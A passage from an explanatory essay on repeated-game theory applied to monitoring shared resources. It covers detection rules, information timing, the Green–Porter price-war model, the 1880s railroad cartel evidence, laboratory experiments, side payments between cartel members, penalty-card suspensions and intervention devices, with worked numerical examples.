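| Rule | Average rounds to catch 2 units of overuse | 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| Flag any single reading above 34.4 | 151 | 5 |
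| Test each 25-round block at 5% | 41 | 17 |
| Cumulative-sum chart | 35 | 5 |

The single-reading rule, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, detects small overuse poorly because it ignores past observations, as *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out. The block test detects large overuse late because it must wait for the block to end. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the standard he set in 1971, which fixes the average time between false alarms and judges each rule by its worst-case detection delay. By that standard, the cumulative-sum chart is close to the best possible.

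The chart also makes it harder to offset overuse with earlier low readings, which a participant can do within a block, because the chart's score cannot fall below zero. Modest overuse can still be profitable, however. A fine of 31 per alarm is just enough to deter overuse of 2 units a round, but a participant who takes 1 extra unit sets off the alarm only about once in 90 rounds. It gains 0.4 a round and pays only about 0.28 a round more in fines than an honest participant. Deterring overuse of 1 unit takes a fine of 44. A participant who can see its score can also overuse while the score is near zero and comply as the score approaches the limit.

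### Delaying the release of information

Keeping the score secret for a while can prevent this kind of timing, and it can also make cooperation easier. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: making the partners more patient, shortening the rounds, and reporting the accumulated information sooner. When everyone sees every action, all three have the same effect. When monitoring is imperfect, greater patience always helps cooperation, but once the partners are patient, shorter rounds and quicker reports make it harder.

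For example, the single alarm on total use sounds in 5% of rounds when everyone is honest and 60% when someone overuses. If the group reacts to every alarm, each participant loses an average of 0.36 a round to false alarms. A mediator could instead record the alarms and publish them after every second round, with the group breaking down only if both rounds had an alarm. One act of overuse then raises the chance of a double alarm from 0.25% to 3%. To deter a gain of 4 from overuse, the loss after a double alarm must be 4/0.0275, or about 145. Honest participants suffer this loss once in 400 pairs of rounds, so they lose an average of 0.36 per pair, or 0.18 a round. If the mediator reports every T rounds and the group breaks down only when all T rounds had an alarm, the average loss falls to 0.36/T a round.

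This result depends on two demanding conditions. First, participants must learn nothing before the report, because anyone who knows that the first round had no alarm can overuse freely in the second. Second, the threatened loss must be possible. At δ = 0.9, a participant loses only about 36 even from a permanent breakdown. Reporting every two rounds requires a δ of about 0.975, and reporting every three rounds requires about 0.999.

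The penalties that work also depend on how information arrives. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010), in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions*, studied two players who act very often. If information arrives as continuous noise, the players can create incentives only by transferring value from one to the other. If it arrives as sudden events, they can also destroy value, as happens when cooperation breaks down.

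Suppose a group watching the noisy meter can respond to an alarm only by destroying value, and sets the threshold so that honest play triggers an alarm in 5% of rounds. Honest participants then lose about 0.7 a round to deter 2 units of overuse. If each round is split into 100 short ones, each with its own decision and reading, the overuse in each is 0.02 units against noise of 0.5, and cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to 5.4%. The loss rises to about 9.4 per original round, more than twice the 4 that cooperation is worth. A 0.1% threshold reduces it only to 5.6. An alarm that responds to sudden events remains 12 times as likely to go off when someone cheats as when nobody does, however short the rounds are, so the loss does not rise. Groups that watch a noisy total should therefore judge it over long periods, even if the meter updates every second.

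Secrecy brings much less when the signals identify individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky compared groups that see every signal with groups in which only a mediator sees them. Hiding signals can never reduce what is achievable, since it leaves participants with fewer ways to deviate. But in games with finitely many actions, under conditions that let the group shift future value from one participant to another, it cuts the efficiency loss by a factor of at most a constant times √(−ln(1 − δ)). The square root is about 2.1 at δ = 0.99 and 3.0 at δ = 0.9999, while the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ) with or without secrecy. They trace the large gains in the 1991 study to a setting in which partners could not make such transfers. The case for delay is therefore strongest for a meter on total use. With individual meters and patient participants, publishing results promptly sacrifices little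 efficiency, though the gain from secrecy can still be large when δ is well below 1.

### A limit on every scheme

Better tests and better timing cannot make up for monitoring that carries too little information. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) make this precise with a bound that caps the gain from deviating at √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs).

Detectability is the chi-squared divergence between the signals under deviation and under compliance. For each possible signal, take the difference between its two probabilities, divide by its probability under compliance, and square the result. Then average over the signals as they occur under compliance. For the alarm with rates of 0.6 and 0.05, this gives

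0.05 × (0.55/0.05)² + 0.95 × (0.55/0.95)² ≈ 6.05 + 0.32 ≈ 6.4.

Nearly all of the information comes from the rare signal. With the noisy meter and 2 units of overuse, one reading has a detectability of only 0.17. Reducing that reading to a yes-or-no alarm at the 5% threshold lowers the detectability to 0.07, so a designer who stores only the alarms loses more than half of the information.

The proof has three steps. The first concerns one round. On the per-round scale, a deviation that gains g must lower the participant's expected continuation payoff by at least g(1 − δ)/δ. A deviation can only do this by changing the probabilities of signals, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its effect is at most the square root of detectability times the variance of the continuation payoff. Deterrence therefore requires a variance of at least

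[(1 − δ)/δ]² × g²/detectability.

With g = 4, δ = 0.9 and a detectability of 6.4, the minimum variance is 0.031. A fine of 7.3 after each alarm produces exactly this variance, so no scheme using that alarm can have a lower one.

The second step sums over rounds. Each round must add new uncertainty about future payoffs. Because payoffs are bounded, that uncertainty cannot accumulate forever and must eventually appear as variation in the payoffs participants receive. The sum cancels one factor of 1 − δ. The third step averages over all rounds and uses the convexity of the ratio of squared gain to detectability to obtain the bound.

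Earlier bounds applied to one history at a time and grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), while this one grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). A scheme can deter overuse very strongly in one round by making the whole future depend on that round, but then the future depends less on every other round. Averaging over the course of play accounts for this tradeoff.

In the running example at δ = 0.9, the bound requires a payoff variance of at least 0.28 to deter a gain of 4 in every round when the alarm has detectability 6.4. With alarm rates of 0.4 and 0.2, detectability falls to 0.25 and the variance must be at least 7.1, a standard deviation of 2.7 a round. A group whose members nearly always comply earns close to 10 every round, so its payoffs don't vary that much, and near-full compliance is impossible unless side payments supply the variation. Sugaya and Wolitzky also analyze a two-player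 prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives 0, and a separate signal of each player's action is correct with some fixed probability. At δ = 0.9, their formula caps the average payoff at 0.87 if the signals are right 60% of the time and at 0.5 if they are right 55% of the time.

The bound holds regardless of who sees which signals, because the proof covers a mediator who sees every signal and privately tells each player what to do. Such a mediator can do at least as well as any scheme the players could run with the same signals, including secret reviews and delayed reports. The bound does not apply when some signal can occur only after cheating, such as a satellite fix that places a boat inside a closed area, because detectability is then infinite.

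Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If everyone sees separate signals of each participant's actions, no signal is extremely rare, and detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, patient groups can sustain almost any payoffs better than the one-round equilibrium. The gap between the two results can be wide. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, detectability must be at least 2 times 1 − δ to come within 10% of full cooperation, and about 340 times is enough.

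When a single noisy meter covers everyone, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, measure monitoring by its channel capacity, the most information it can convey in a round. If each participant's share of that capacity is much smaller than the discount rate, cooperation is impossible. A meter that works well for five participants may therefore be useless for five hundred, in which case the designer has to add information about individuals, for instance through random checks.

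## Setting the length and severity of a punishment

Permanent breakdown works badly for a group that relies on one noisy meter. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average even if nobody cheats. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses punishments that end after a fixed time instead.

### Price wars without cheating

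Green and Porter's model describes a cartel whose members sell an identical product. Each firm chooses its output in secret. Everyone sees the market price, which depends on total output and on random swings in demand that nobody observes directly. The firms agree on restricted outputs, a trigger price and the length of a punishment.

1. In a normal round, each firm produces its restricted output.
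2. If the price falls below the trigger, a price war begins in the next round. Each firm produces what it would choose if the game lasted a single round.
3. After the fixed number of rounds, everyone returns to the restricted outputs, whatever happened to prices during the war.

A firm that secretly produces more earns more immediately, but it also makes a price war more likely. If the trigger price and the war's length are set right, the expected loss outweighs the gain and no firm cheats. Price wars still break out, because weak demand alone can push the price below the trigger.

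The firms can work this out, so they know that a low price reflects weak demand and not cheating. Green and Porter explain that they fight the price war anyway because, if firms ignored low prices, a firm could overproduce without consequence and restraint would no longer be in anyone's interest. During the war, no firm gains by cutting output alone, but all the firms would be better off if they agreed to cancel the war. Any punishment that hurts the punishers has this weakness.

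The model fits groups in a stable setting where participants can change only how much they take and everyone sees the same imperfect signal of behaviour. Since quantity is the only choice, the group cannot single out a suspect, so any punishment falls on everyone.

Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce a sudden price collapse followed by a recovery. Economists had usually read this pattern as a failed cartel trying again, and some concluded that regulators had no need to step in. By the same reasoning, a quota scheme with occasional breakdowns may be working well, and a designer who eliminated the breakdowns would also eliminate the deterrent to cheating.

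### The shortest breakdown that deters

The running example again uses the single alarm on total use, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.05. After an alarm, everyone overuses for T rounds, earning 6 a round instead of 10, and then returns to the quotas.

Let W be the value today of being in a cooperative round, over and above what permanent overuse would bring. The participant earns 4 extra in this round. If no alarm sounds, the next round is cooperative too and W is available again. If one sounds, W becomes available T rounds later than it otherwise would. So

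W = 4 + δ[(1 − q) + qδ^T]W, which gives W = 4/[1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^T)].

An alarm therefore costs each participant δ(1 − δ^T)W. Overusing raises the chance of an alarm by p − q and brings a gain of 4, so it does not pay when

4 ≤ (p − q) × δ(1 − δ^T)W.

Substituting for W and simplifying gives

1 − δ ≤ δ(1 − δ^T)(p − 2q).

False alarms enter twice, because they reduce W as well as p − q, and W is what a cheat stands to lose.

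At δ = 0.9, the condition requires 0.9^T to be at most 0.78, so a breakdown must last at least T = 3 rounds. Each participant loses about 6.3 in a two-round breakdown, less than the 7.3 needed to deter overuse with this alarm, and 8.7 in a three-round breakdown. With three-round breakdowns, the average payoff is about 9.57 a round, compared with 8.76 if the breakdown is permanent. In the long run, about one round in eight is a breakdown round.

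| δ | Shortest workable breakdown | Average payoff | Average payoff with permanent breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 rounds | 9.63 | 9.58 |
| 0.8 | 4 rounds | 9.58 | 9.33 |
| 0.9 | 3 rounds | 9.57 | 8.76 |
| 0.99 | 3 rounds | 9.49 | 6.67 |

When δ is below 2/3, even a permanent breakdown fails to deter cheating. Above 2/3, the choice of length matters more as participants become more patient, because they care more about the distant future, which a permanent breakdown almost certainly spoils. Greater patience allows a shorter breakdown, but its length T must always exceed 1/(p − 2q), which is 2 here.

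The payoffs in the third column fall short of 9.64, the best possible with this alarm, because a breakdown has to last a whole number of rounds and three rounds is slightly more punishment than necessary. The group could make up the difference by using a public lottery to decide whether each alarm starts a breakdown. At δ = 0.9, starting the three-round breakdown after 82% of alarms would be just enough to deter overuse and would raise the average payoff to 9.64.

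If q is at least half of p, the right side of the condition is zero or negative, and no breakdown length works, however patient the players are. At p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, the group needs an eight-round breakdown and averages only 7.98. If q rises to 0.3, false alarms cancel the whole benefit of cooperation, as they did with the fine. The limit is one half because a single act of overuse gains 4 and cooperation is also worth 4 a round. If overuse gained 8 and nothing else changed, q would have to be less than a third of p.

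### Small overuse

The calculation so far allows only one size of overuse, 10 units. In Green and Porter's model, firms can choose any output, so the punishment must also deter small increases, which can be harder to deter than large ones.

Suppose the alarm sounds when the reading of total use passes a threshold, and that the noise in the reading follows a bell-shaped distribution. A participant who takes 2 extra units gains 0.8, at the same rate as before, but raises the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 10%. With a three-round breakdown, this adds 0.46 to the participant's expected loss, which is less than the gain, so the overuse is worthwhile. A seven-round breakdown deters overuse of 2 units, but deterring every size of overuse takes 14 rounds and reduces the average payoff to 8.97.

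A slightly looser quota can make long breakdowns unnecessary. Green and Porter note that when a cartel chooses its normal output, trigger price and price-war length together, the best normal output is higher than a monopolist's. The firms give up some profit in normal rounds so that price wars can be rarer or shorter. Near the monopoly output, raising output slightly barely reduces the group's profit but noticeably reduces what each firm can gain by cheating.

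### When nobody knows how patient participants are

All these lengths depend on δ, which a designer can seldom measure. Participants may also disagree about how long the arrangement will last. A longer breakdown covers a wider range of patience at a price:

| Breakdown | Deters 10-unit overuse for every δ from | Average payoff if δ is in fact 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 0.81 | 9.57 |
| 4 rounds | 0.74 | 9.46 |
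| 6 rounds | 0.69 | 9.30 |
| Permanent | 0.67 | 8.76 |

Punishing for four rounds instead of three reduces the payoff by 0.11 a round if participants turn out to be patient, but it keeps the scheme working if δ is only 0.75. The 82% lottery balances gain and loss exactly at δ = 0.9, so it fails if participants are even slightly less patient.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies such robust schemes in general. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies remain best replies for every discount factor above some level. The concept is named after David Blackwell, who introduced it in 1962 for single-person decisions. The three-round breakdown is a Blackwell equilibrium because it works for every δ above 0.81.

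How restrictive the requirement is depends on what participants can see. When everyone sees every action, a version of the folk theorem still holds. The floor on payoffs may be higher, because in some games the harshest punishment requires the punishers to act at random. They will do so only if their payoffs in later rounds make them indifferent between their actions, and those payoffs have to be matched exactly to δ. Punishment in the running example involves no random choices, so its floor stays at 6.

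When everyone sees the same noisy signal and there is no public lottery, Cavounidis and colleagues find that participants almost always either take definite actions or play an equilibrium of the one-round game in any given round. They give an example of the random play this excludes. Two partners see a good signal 90% of the time if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. If each occasionally defects at random, the signal reveals the other's defection far better. The best equal payoff rises from 1 to about 1.04, but only if the partners know δ precisely.

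Private signals are the hardest case. If each participant has its own signal and the errors are independent, then in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, only the one-round equilibrium survives, which in the running example would mean permanent overuse. A participant following a definite plan cannot tell from its own signals whether the others have seen grounds to punish it. The others will therefore act on their signals only if they are exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, and indifference at one δ disappears at another. A designer who is unsure how patient the participants are should prefer a public signal, a fixed response to it and a penalty somewhat larger than the minimum.

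### Harsh punishments followed by forgiveness

Returning to the one-round equilibrium is a self-enforcing punishment, but it may be too mild. In many games, participants can punish one another more severely if they have an incentive to do so.

In 1988 the economist Dilip Abreu showed how to give participants a reason to carry out punishments. His penal codes consist of an agreed course of play and one punishment course for each participant. Any deviation by a participant, including refusing to carry out a punishment, starts that participant's punishment course from the beginning, whatever the deviation was. Abreu proved that when all actions are visible, a code of this simple form can sustain any outcome that an equilibrium can sustain, using each participant's worst equilibrium as that participant's punishment.

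The worst equilibrium often starts harshly and then improves. Adding a third action to the running example, taking everything within reach, shows why. If all five players do this, each earns 0 for the round. A player who does anything else while the other four take everything earns at most 3. Taking everything while the others keep to their quotas gains no more than ordinary overuse does. The players respond to any deviation by all taking everything for one round, then returning to the quotas.

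One harsh round of punishment is enough to deter overuse at δ = 0.4. A participant who overuses gains 4 now and loses 10 in the next round, which is worth 4 today. A participant who refuses to join in the punishment gains at most 3, but the group then repeats the round, a loss again worth 4 today. Participants are therefore willing to carry out the punishment because cooperation resumes afterwards. A permanent breakdown to a payoff of 6 deters overuse only if δ is at least 0.5, so one very bad round can deter participants whom endless moderate losses would not.

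With the noisy alarm and δ = 0.9, one such round can replace three rounds of overuse as punishment if everyone carries it out. The average payoff is again about 9.57. The harsher penalty helps impatient groups, but it cannot eliminate the losses from false alarms.

In 1986, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti extended the analysis to cartels that see only a noisy price. They found that the best equilibrium that treats all firms alike needs just two continuation payoffs, the highest and the lowest that any such equilibrium can give. After each round, the firms either continue with the best equilibrium or switch to the worst, depending on the price. The worst equilibrium begins with one harsh round, after which the firms either return to the best equilibrium or start the worst one again, also depending on the price. As Pearce wrote in 1992, "only two quantities are ever produced" (quoted in the blog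 post *green porter model and aps1986*, 2010).

In the running example with the two original actions, the extreme payoffs are the cooperative payoff and the payoff from permanent overuse. At δ = 0.9, a 22% chance of permanent breakdown after each alarm gives an average payoff of 9.64, the same as an 82% chance of a three-round breakdown. Only the expected loss matters, so a group can use the extreme payoffs without lowering its average payoff, but it does not have to.

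The extremes bring a real advantage when the group sees a meter reading and can choose the threshold. Pearce's explanation is that a milder penalty requires the group to punish a wider range of signals, and the added signals are worse at separating good behaviour from bad. With the bell-shaped noise from above and δ = 0.9, the shortest breakdowns that deter a 10-unit overuse are:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Shortest breakdown | Average payoff |
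|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3 rounds | 9.57 |
| 1% | 33% | 5 rounds | 9.86 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 34 rounds | 9.97 |

If the threshold were slightly stricter than the last one, even a permanent breakdown would not deter overuse. Strict thresholds are also poor at deterring small overuse. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even a permanent breakdown does not deter a participant from taking 2 extra units. And if the designer has underestimated how often a freak reading occurs, a 34-round breakdown does much more harm than a three-round one. Rare, severe punishment therefore suits a group that understands its meter well and whose overuse comes in large amounts.

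### A resource that the punishment can deplete

In the running example, a breakdown does no lasting damage. In a fishery, overuse today leaves fewer fish tomorrow, so the punishment changes the resource the group is trying to protect. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, designed a punishment scheme for this case that starts harsh and then becomes forgiving.

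At least three users harvest a fish stock that grows between seasons. Everyone sees the stock at the start and end of each season, so they can calculate the total catch, but nobody sees the others' catches. Fish cost more to catch as they become scarcer, and below a certain stock level harvesting loses money. The scheme has two phases.

1. In the cooperative phase, the users harvest down to the stock that maximises their joint long-run profit and share the catch equally.
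2. If the stock ends a season lower than planned, then in the next season everyone overharvests so heavily that they all lose money.
3. If the stock ends the punishment season at exactly the prescribed level, the users let it recover and return to the cooperative phase. Otherwise they punish again.

Tarui and colleagues choose the punishment catch so that the loss in the harsh season cancels the value of the cooperation that follows. A user's total payoff from the start of the punishment is then zero. No punishment can push the payoff lower, because anyone can earn zero by never fishing.

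The scheme is an equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, when the stock is at its natural maximum, cooperating for good must be worth at least as much as the most a user could earn in one season of cheating. If this is true at the maximum, it is provably true at every lower level too. Second, in the punishment season, the other users' catches alone must push the stock so low that a user who departs from the plan cannot make a profit.

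In a numerical example with δ = 0.9, the second condition holds for four users but fails for three, because each user in a larger group contributes a smaller share of the punishment, so one user's absence matters less. As the group grows further, each user's share of the cooperative profit shrinks, which makes cheating relatively more attractive and cooperation harder again. Tarui and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason and Phillips in which groups of three cooperated more than groups of two, four or five.

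Faster stock growth can make the punishment harder to enforce, because the stock may recover so well after a season of cheating that a user can fish at a profit while the others punish.

The scheme assumes that the stock grows predictably and that everyone measures it exactly, so there are no false alarms. Few fisheries meet these conditions. With random growth, a poor breeding season could look like cheating, and the users would respond by overfishing an already weakened stock. The model's growth curve also lets the stock recover from any level above zero, whereas some real fish populations stay low after a collapse. Overuse is therefore a dangerous punishment for a resource that might not recover, even if the threat is credible.

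### The railroad cartel

The main field evidence on temporary punishments comes from the Joint Executive Committee, a US railroad cartel, legal at the time, that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s. Albert Fink, who ran the cartel, announced an official rate and had men count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railroads could therefore see one another's quantities but not their rivals' secret discounts, so their monitoring problem was a variation on the one in the model.

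In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether railroads switched between collusive and competitive pricing. He estimated a demand equation and a pricing equation together and let the pricing equation jump between a high and a low level. The Great Lakes opened to ships each spring and took traffic from the railroads, which helped him separate changes in demand from changes in pricing. In his preferred version, he used a statistical procedure to infer which weeks were price wars.

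A model with two price levels fitted the data far better than a model with one. Over the 328 weeks, the rate averaged about 28 cents per hundred pounds in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars. Green and Porter infer from similar estimates that there was about one price war a year, lasting about ten weeks.

Price jumps alone do not show that the price wars were punishments. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, therefore examined what triggered them. He let the chance of a war depend on whether one was already under way and on signs of cheating, such as an unusually large market share for one railroad. Estimates he gave in a 2022 lecture on the study imply that cooperation lasted about 38 weeks at a time and wars about 14 weeks, with the railroads at war 28% of the time. During cooperation, prices were close to the monopoly level. Because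 his model gives a war the same chance of ending every week, it cannot show whether Fink set the length of wars in advance.

The triggers, an unusually large market share for one railroad or unusually high total demand, made a war only somewhat more likely, and their effects were marginally significant. Ellison estimated that a railroad could have gained 10% in market share by cheating while raising the chance of a war by only a few percentage points, so cheating would have been profitable. Perhaps Fink was too slow to punish, and Ellison found suggestive signs that the railroads did cut prices in secret. Alternatively, Fink may have used a better signal that is not in the data. The sample has only 8 to 11 wars, which is too few to settle the question with much confidence.

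Later work has not settled the question either. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, added grain prices from Chicago and New York and found that unexpected movements in the New York price, rather than unusual market shares, set off the breakdowns in cooperation. This fits Green and Porter's account, in which outside shocks can start price wars. But the dates of the wars are uncertain. Cooperation had broken down in 125 weeks according to the press reports that Porter also used, and in 77 according to an 1893 US Senate report.

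*The JEC Revisited* (2009) argues instead that heavy debt made the railroads less able to sustain an agreement. The railroad express companies, which had lent money rather than borrowed it, ran a cartel in the same period without any breakdowns. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm desperate for cash behaves like one with a low δ.

The railroad record gives good evidence that the cartel alternated between two price levels and moderate evidence that surprises in the market set off the price wars. It does not show that the wars were severe or predictable enough to deter cheating.

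### Temporary and permanent punishment in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher knows the payoffs and sees every choice. In *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, Rojas had 288 students play a two-player version of the problem in fixed pairs for 33 rounds. They knew that the game would last at least 30 rounds and then end at random. Each student chose a low or a high output. Demand had a 60% chance of being normal, a 20% chance of being strong, and a 20% chance of being weak.

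Rojas varied what players knew. In one treatment they learned the state of demand before choosing, and in another they learned it only after the round. In both, they could work out what their partner had done. In the third they saw only their own profit. With one set of payoffs, a player who chose low output and earned 2.10 could not tell whether demand was weak or the partner had cheated when demand was normal, which is the ambiguity in Green and Porter's model.

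| What players knew | Both chose low output, first payoffs | Second payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Demand before choosing | 51% | 71% |
| Demand after the round | 59% | 71% |
| Own profit only | 31% | 41% |

The second set of payoffs made cheating less attractive. For players who care only about their expected payoff, punishments of three rounds or more could sustain cooperation under noisy monitoring with this set, but no length could with the first. Yet players reacted similarly to low prices under both sets. Risk aversion may partly explain this, because after Rojas accounted for the level he measured among the students, punishments of six rounds or more could also sustain cooperation under the first set.

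Rojas compared players' choices with punishment rules of different lengths. Under noisy monitoring, a rule of permanent price war after a low price correctly predicted the pair's outcome in 72% of rounds with the first set of payoffs and 62% with the second. A rule of three-round price war did so in 50% and 51% of rounds. Players also seem to have waited for a lower price than the theory's trigger before they stopped cooperating.

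The 72% and 62% figures overstate the evidence for permanent punishment. Every session used the same sequence of demand, and the first weak round was the second, so permanent punishment triggered by weak demand predicts almost no cooperation after the opening rounds. Cooperation declined over time in every treatment, and this strategy could fit that decline even if something else caused it. But permanent punishment also fitted best when Rojas based the trigger on each player's own history of prices, and his main results held in extra sessions with a different sequence of demand.

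Rojas concludes that the experiment supports trigger strategies in general but casts doubt on reading temporary price wars in real markets as evidence for the model. Green and Porter's theory does allow permanent wars, but they cost more than temporary ones. The students had little chance to agree on a shorter war. Before the first round, each could send one message from a fixed menu, which included threats to stop cooperating forever or "for some time", but no message named a number of rounds. They could not communicate after that, so a player who was ready to resume cooperation had to risk being the only one. A designer can remove that risk by announcing the length beforehand and setting one date for everyone to return to the quotas.

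## Choosing who pays and in what form

A group with a single noisy meter may have to punish everyone after an alarm, but in some markets punishing everyone does not deter cheating.

### Why punishing everyone can fail

Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, studied cartels whose members see one another's sales but not prices, as in the lysine cartel, so any firm can secretly undercut the agreed price. In their model, total demand is fixed, and the probability of each division of sales among the firms varies smoothly with their prices. If all firms change their prices by the same small amount, those probabilities stay the same.

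Suppose two firms serve ten customers, and a price war begins whenever either firm sells to eight or more. At equal prices, each customer is equally likely to choose either firm, so each firm has a 5.47% chance of reaching eight. If one firm cuts its price slightly, so that each customer chooses it with a probability of 51%, its chance of reaching eight rises to 6.21% and its rival's falls to 4.80%. The chance of a price war therefore rises only from 10.94% to 11.01%. Halving the price cut would shrink this increase to about a quarter of its size but only halve the extra profit. A small enough cut is therefore always profitable, no matter how severe the war is or how patient the firms are.

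The proof for any number of firms uses symmetry. Take a pattern of sales, such as one firm with eight customers and another with two, without regard to which firm is which. A small price cut changes the chance of that pattern by the same amount whichever firm makes it. If all the firms make the same cut, the chance does not change, so these equal effects add up to zero and each must be zero. So under any rule that treats all firms alike, a firm's best price is the one it would charge in a single round. Harrington and Skrzypacz add that destroying more value after a suspicious result does not help either, because a small cut still does not change the chance of that result.

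The result depends on demand changing smoothly with price. If every customer goes to the cheapest firm, even a tiny price cut brings in all the sales, and the firms can agree to start a price war whenever one of them sells everything. Two firms competing for three customers can then collude if δ is at least 2/3. With only two customers they cannot collude at any δ, because one firm gets both customers half the time even when nobody cheats.

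The running example also avoids this problem, because overuse raises the group's total and the alarm responds to the total. A computing budget that participants always use up is closer to the cartel's case, because one participant's extra use shows up only as smaller shares for the others. The designer then has to treat participants differently according to their shares.

### Payments from those above quota to those below

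The remedy in the cartel model is a fee z that each firm pays on every unit it sells, and the other firms divide the money equally. A firm that sells one more unit pays the fee and loses its share of the fee another firm would have paid on that unit. With n firms, these add up to z × n/(n − 1), and the firms set prices as if this were a production cost.

Suppose the two firms have no costs and would each charge 1 in ordinary competition. A fee of 1 acts like a cost of 2, so if customers respond only to the difference in prices, the price rises to 3. Each firm expects to sell five units and earn 15 a round instead of 5. The payments cancel out on average, and the firms don't need a price war.

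A firm must be willing to pay after a round of high sales. The largest possible bill is 10, for a firm that sold to all ten customers. If it refuses, competition returns permanently and costs it 10 in every later round, so it will pay if 10 ≤ 10δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that the scheme can support any price if firms are patient enough, though they warn against taking this literally because real customers buy less as prices rise.

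Several cartels disguised such payments as trade, including the citric acid cartel of 1991–1995, the graphite electrodes cartel of 1992–1997 and the producers of vitamins A and E. A firm that had sold too much bought output at an inflated price from a firm that had sold too little. The scheme depends on accurate sales figures, and getting them is a separate problem when firms report their own sales.

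### What each penalty costs the innocent

Suppose each of the five participants in the running example has its own alarm, with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and δ is 0.9. The penalty for an alarm must then be at least 7.3 to deter overuse. A suspended participant has no access and earns 0. Suppose the other four take over its quota and each gains 2. The group then recovers 8 of the 10 that the suspended participant loses.

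| Penalty after an alarm | Average payoff when everyone is honest | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 7.3 to the others | 10 | Something to pay with, and a reason to pay |
| One-round suspension, with the others taking over the quota | 9.91 | A way to block use or to see it during the suspension |
| One-round suspension, with the quota left unused | 9.57 | The same |
| Permanent exclusion | 6.90 | A reliable way to keep offenders out |
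| Enforcer ruins the resource for everyone for one round | 9.57 | Only an alarm on total use, and a commitment to carry out the threat |

The row for exclusion leaves out what participants gain from one another's removal. The last row uses a single alarm on total use with the same error rates.

Suspending a participant avoids waste only to the extent that others use the freed quota. If nobody uses it, suspending one person wastes as much per person punished as ruining the resource for all five. A fishing season may be too short for other boats to use a suspended boat's quota, whereas a scheduler can reassign computing time immediately.

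Permanent exclusion is much harsher than necessary with this alarm. An honest participant would last 20 rounds on average before a false alarm removed it. If the alarm went off falsely only once in 1,000 rounds and caught 12% of overuse, exclusion would still deter overuse of 10 units, and the average payoff would be 9.91. Exclusion is therefore better suited to cases where the evidence is very strong.

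### Penalty cards

Olszewski and Safronov (2015), in *Penalty-card strategies in repeated games*, develop a scheme of suspensions modelled on penalty cards in sport. It is for groups whose members see every action but not one another's circumstances, such as how badly someone needs the resource that week. In each round, participants state their circumstances and take the actions that maximise the group's total payoff. Claims of great need take resources from others, so participants would exaggerate if their claims had no later consequences for them.

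1. One participant, chosen at random, starts with one card. Only one active participant holds cards at any time.
2. After each round, a public lottery may give the holder another card or cancel all its cards. If the cards are cancelled, another participant, also chosen at random, receives a first card.
3. A claim that costs the others more than average shifts the lottery against the participant who made it, and a claim that leaves them better off shifts it in that participant's favour.
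4. A holder who reaches the limit of n cards goes on suspension for a random number of rounds, M on average. During this time everyone, including the suspended participant, acts to maximise the total payoff of the others.
5. On its return, the participant loses one card and is therefore one card short of the limit.
6. If anyone takes an action that the rules do not prescribe, including during a suspension, the group returns to the one-round equilibrium for good.

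A holder with k cards gains one with probability k/(2(k + 1)) on average and loses all k with probability 1/(2(k + 1)), so the expected number of cards stays the same. Starting from one card, a holder has a one in n chance of reaching the limit before its cards are cancelled. Olszewski and Safronov's proof failed when they tried other probabilities. If cards accumulated too quickly, suspensions were too frequent, and if too slowly, participants had too little reason to be truthful.

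As δ approaches 1, the group can raise the limit, and its average payoff slowly approaches the best possible total. By their formulas, somebody is on suspension in about 12% of rounds if the limit is 10 cards and a suspension lasts one round on average. Raising the limit to 1,000 cards only reduces this to about 6%. The incentive proof also requires long suspensions, which increase the share of rounds in which somebody is suspended.

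A designer can borrow the structure without the exact lottery, for instance by giving a participant a card for each alarm and suspending them at the third. This resembles the graduated sanctions that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. Cards limit the harm from a single false alarm, but they also make the penalty for the first offences light, so the suspension has to be severe enough that getting one card closer to it deters cheating.

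### An enforcer that degrades the resource

Suspension works only if someone can keep the offender away from the resource or the offender stays away voluntarily. Xiao, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Repeated Games With Intervention*, consider a device that can only lower payoffs and cannot make anyone stay away. The designer programs it in advance, so it has no interests of its own.

In the main example, users send data through one server, and a user's payoff depends on its sending rate and on the server's spare capacity. After a deviation, the device floods the server with its own traffic. Suppose ten users can each send 1 unit a second and the server handles 10. If all ten send at full rate, the device needs to add only 1 unit to keep every payoff at zero, because the other nine users and the device still fill the server if one user slows down. The punishment is therefore an equilibrium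 of the single round and can last indefinitely without promising a return to cooperation. However, users are indifferent about taking part, so a cautious designer would want a device that can fill the server without their help.

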